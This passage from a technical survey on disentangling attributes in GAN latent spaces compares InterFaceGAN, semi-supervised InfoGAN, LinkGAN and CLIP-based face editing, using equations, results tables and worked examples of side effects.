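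The cosine between two directions in Z should therefore equal the correlation between the attributes in the generated images. Shen and colleagues measured both on the same 500,000 faces:

| Pair | Cosine between directions | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

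The two columns agree closely, so the overlap between the directions mostly reflects how often the attributes occur together.

To change one attribute without the other, InterFaceGAN subtracts the shared part. Take n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which are 60 degrees apart. Their inner product is 0.5, so a unit step along n₁ also moves the code 0.5 along n₂. The corrected direction is

$$n_1 - (n_1^T n_2)\,n_2 = (1, 0) - 0.5\,(0.5, 0.866) = (0.75, -0.433)$$

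This direction's inner product with n₂ is 0.375 − 0.375 = 0, so moving along it doesn't change the second attribute's score. Its inner product with n₁ is 0.75, so the first attribute still changes, but a quarter less.

Holding two attributes fixed takes more care because their directions may overlap. Subtracting the gender and age parts from the glasses direction separately would leave an inner product of 0.52 − 0.52 − 0.38 × 0.49 = −0.19 with the gender direction, so adding glasses would make the face more feminine. Shen and colleagues instead subtract the projection onto the plane that contains both directions. With the cosines in the table, this means subtracting 0.44 of the gender direction and 0.16 of the age direction. The resulting direction raises the glasses score 71% as much as the original.

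A weaker effect requires a longer step. Shen and colleagues found that faces stopped resembling the original person once the code was more than about five units from the boundary, a distance that fewer than one random code in a million reaches.

After the subtraction, the edit direction has zero cosine with the direction of each attribute held fixed by construction, so the example faces are the only evidence that the edit works. The correlations between scores in the table do not change, because random codes still go through the same generator.

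### Where the subtraction fails

Shen and colleagues ran the same analysis on StyleGAN. In Z, ageing a face also added glasses, and the subtraction fixed this. In W, long edits worked better even before the subtraction, but ageing still added glasses. The subtraction made almost no difference in W because the fitted age direction was already nearly perpendicular to the glasses direction, which left almost nothing to subtract.

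If the glasses score depended only on the distance from the glasses boundary, as the linear model assumes, a step parallel to that boundary could not add glasses. The scores in W must therefore depend on the code in some other way, at least over long distances. Shen and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN stores age and glasses together as one style when they tend to occur together in the training photographs. Chen, Zhao and colleagues found the opposite problem in StyleGAN2, where the two directions overlapped too much. Both problems make the subtraction unreliable in W, which is otherwise the better space for editing.

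### A few labels during training

InfoGAN rewards codes that a network can read back from the image, whatever those codes mean. Spurr, Aksan and Hilliges (2017), in *Guiding InfoGAN with Semi-Supervision*, fixed the meaning of some codes with labelled photographs. They split the codes into a group c_ss that should match the labels and a group c_us that is free to find other factors. The free codes have the usual InfoGAN reward. The labelled ones have a separate reading network, Q_ss, with the reward

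$$L_{IS} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log Q_{ss}(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{c,z}\big[\log Q_{ss}(c_{ss} \mid G(z,c))\big] + \text{constant}$$

The first average runs over real images x with labels y and trains only Q_ss. The second runs over generated images and trains only the generator. In plain InfoGAN, the generator and the reading network can converge on any shared mapping from codes to digits, such as digit = c₁ + c₂. Here the reading network learns to recognise digits from labelled real images, so the reward falls if c₁ is 3 and the generator draws a 7.

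The number of labels needed was small for simple images and larger for varied ones:

| Images | Labelled images | Share of training set | InfoGAN without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 132 | 0.22% | Found the digits |
| Faces (CelebA) | 1,511 | 1% | Did not find the four chosen attributes |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 7,326 | 10% | Did not find the digits |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 5,000 | 10% | Had difficulty finding the kinds |

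Spurr and colleagues needed about 13 labels per digit to see a clear effect on MNIST. On CelebA, 1% labeled data was enough for the codes to take on the meanings of the labels, but training was unstable until the share reached 20%.

They tested the codes with a separate classifier, which checked whether a generated image showed the requested class. This measures whether a code sets its attribute. It cannot detect whether the code changes something else too, and the reward has the same blind spot. Suppose that digits have labels but slants do not, and that a generator computes

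digit = c₁ and slant = c₁ + c₂,

counting round from 9 to 0. Q_ss reads c₁ correctly from the digit, and the other network recovers c₂ as slant minus digit. Both rewards reach their maximum, every combination of digit and slant still occurs equally often, and the classifier finds no errors. Yet a user who changes the digit also changes the slant.

Labels for one attribute may do little to disentangle the others. Spurr and colleagues report that the free codes for MNIST still controlled the orientation and width of the digits. On SVHN, the free codes captured different factors depending on the number of labels. On CIFAR-10, a free code had no clear meaning even when every training image had a label.

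### Reserving coordinates for part of the picture

Attributes such as the shape of the mouth belong to one part of a face, so a designer can assign coordinates to parts instead of to attributes. *LinkGAN* does this with an extra loss. Zhu, Yang and colleagues, in *LinkGAN*, start from a trained StyleGAN2, choose a region of the image and reserve some coordinates of W for it, usually the first 64 of the 512. Training then continues with two penalties:

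$$L_{\text{in}} = \big\| M \odot \big(G(w + \alpha p_{\text{rest}}) - G(w)\big) \big\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{out}} = \big\| (1-M) \odot \big(G(w + \alpha p_{\text{link}}) - G(w)\big) \big\|^2$$

The mask M equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. p_link is Gaussian noise on the reserved coordinates, p_rest is noise on the others, and α sets the size of the noise. The first penalty grows when the other coordinates change the region, and the second grows when the reserved coordinates change anything outside it. Computing both penalties only once every eight training steps keeps the added computation low.

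This needs no attribute labels. For a fixed region, such as the area around one eye in aligned portraits, a rectangular mask is enough. For an object whose position varies between images, such as a church or a car, an existing segmentation network, which labels each pixel by what it shows, supplies the mask. That network was trained on labelled images, so in this case the method still depends on labels indirectly.

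Zhu and colleagues compared their edits of three facial regions with edits made by other StyleGAN methods. ReSeFa looks for directions in a finished generator that affect a chosen region, and StyleCLIP edits images to match a text. Each cell gives the mean squared change in pixel values, in thousandths, first inside the region and then outside it. Good edits have a high first number and a low second one.

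| Method | Eyes | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkGAN | 5.25 / 2.24 | 1.82 / 2.25 | 3.10 / 2.21 |
| StyleSpace (single channels) | 3.81 / 18.21 | 0.40 / 14.30 | 3.60 / 19.04 |
| ReSeFa | 5.90 / 61.14 | 1.12 / 60.40 | 2.02 / 50.55 |
| StyleCLIP | 3.91 / 74.17 | 1.91 / 72.73 | 3.81 / 65.42 |

LinkGAN's edits changed the rest of the face six to nine times less than edits made with single channels of StyleSpace. LinkGAN had an advantage in this comparison because its training directly penalised such changes, while the other methods worked on unmodified generators. The separation is also incomplete, since LinkGAN's nose edits changed the image more outside the nose region than inside it.

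Image quality fell slightly, with FID rising from 3.98 to 5.00 on FFHQ faces, from 8.44 to 9.85 on animal faces, and by only about 0.15 on cars and churches. For EG3D, which generates three-dimensional faces, FID stayed about the same (4.28 before and 4.25 after). There, the reserved coordinates changed the mouth's shape as well as its appearance in the image.

Reserving too few or too many coordinates for the eyes leaves them entangled with the rest of the face. With eight reserved, changing the other 504 still altered the eyes by an average of 17.45 (on the same scale as the table). With 256 reserved, that fell to 0.43, but changing the reserved coordinates altered the rest of the face by 24.78, compared with 0.86 for eight. Zhu and colleagues chose 64, which gave the smallest sum of the two changes.

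LinkGAN's two penalties separate the eyes from the rest of the face, but they don't separate the factors within the eyes from one another. The noise on the 64 reserved coordinates is Gaussian, so rotating those coordinates among themselves changes neither penalty. A rotation of all 512 coordinates has 130,816 angles. The penalties constrain the 64 × 448 = 28,672 that would mix the two groups and leave the other 102,144 free. Iris colour, eyelid opening and the wrinkles beside the eyes can therefore remain mixed within the 64. An attribute such as age, which affects the whole face, has no group of its own.

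*LinkGAN* can open one eye and leave the other shut. In photographs, the two eyes nearly always match, and the mapping network can still produce matching pairs of codes because the coordinates of W can be dependent. That match disappears when a user resamples only one group of coordinates. Zhu and colleagues report that resampling part of the code sometimes makes an image inconsistent, as one would expect if the separated parts are correlated in the data.

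*SemanticStyleGAN* (2021) uses a generator built to draw the parts of a face separately and then assemble them. It trains on photographs paired with maps that show which part each pixel belongs to. Its face model learned from CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 face photographs with hand-made maps, so it requires far more labelling than the 1,511 yes-or-no examples that Spurr and colleagues used for faces.

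*Cache-enabled Generative Joint Source-Channel Coding for Evolving Semantic Communications* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code in which two vectors hold coarse information about the whole face and 23 others control details such as the shape of the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. The maps of facial parts cannot separate the information in the two coarse vectors, because it affects every part.

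Tang and colleagues use this layout to send face pictures over a radio link. The sender finds a code that reproduces the photograph and transmits the code instead of the pixels. If an earlier picture had a similar mouth, the sender replaces the mouth's part of the code with that mouth's number in a shared store. The system needed an average of one symbol for every 224 values in the image, while the other systems needed one for every 128 at comparable visual quality. Reusing a stored mouth is useful only if it leaves the rest of the face intact, so the result supports the claim that the parts are separate. The support is indirect because the saving also comes from the compactness of the codes, and Tang and colleagues judged the quality of whole pictures, not the side effects of changing one part.

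### Correlations in the labels

Labels can introduce correlations of their own. *Latent to Latent* (2022) trains a network to edit faces by requesting a change in one labelled attribute at a time. The labels fall into clusters that share a lot of information, such as beard, moustache, facial hair and sideburns. Changing one label alone could therefore specify an impossible face, such as a bearded man with no facial hair. No training method could separate these two attributes, because one is part of the meaning of the other. Glasses and age also go together in the photographs, but not by definition, since a young person can wear glasses.

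Other labels depend on the people who assigned them. Spurr and colleagues chose "attractive" as one of the four attributes for their CelebA codes. If the annotators' judgements varied with youth, make-up or gender, a code that matched the label perfectly would change those too.

Text prompts replace labels with a model that has learned from captioned pictures, and that model has absorbed correlations too. Shabrina and colleagues studied an editor of this kind, called PPE (for predict, prevent and evaluate), on a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and tries to prevent side effects in two steps. A language model first predicts which attributes are likely to accompany the requested one. A penalty then discourages changes to those attributes while a small network, M, learns the edit. The edited code is

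$$\hat{w} = w + 0.1 \times 3.0 \times M(w)$$

where w is a code in W+, so each layer has its own part of the edit. The prevention step was not enough. Asked for "bangs" (a fringe), the editor still gave men make-up and more feminine features, and it exaggerated a woman's make-up.

Shabrina and colleagues blame a term in the training loss that limits the total size of the edit but lets it spread over every layer. Their abstract describes the remedy as a sparsity penalty, which would push most of the changes towards zero, but the remedy they tested is simpler and stricter. They kept the edit in layers 4 to 7 and deleted it from the other 14, which removed the make-up from their example of a man.

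They also report that the edit became sparser, with its average absolute size falling from 0.152 to 0.041 (27% of the original) and its overall length from 23.1 to 13.2 (57%). But if an edit were spread evenly over all 18 layers, deleting 14 of them would by itself leave 22% of the average size and 47% of the length. The figures therefore mostly reflect how many layers the mask deletes rather than how the face looks. The published comparison shows one man and one woman. A more direct test would run gender and make-up classifiers on many edited faces, as earlier studies of editing directions did.

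The mask works for a fringe because make-up and most gender cues happen to lie in other layers. It could not separate a fringe from another feature in layers 4 to 7, and someone would have to choose new layers for each kind of edit. The generator and CLIP still associate a fringe with women.
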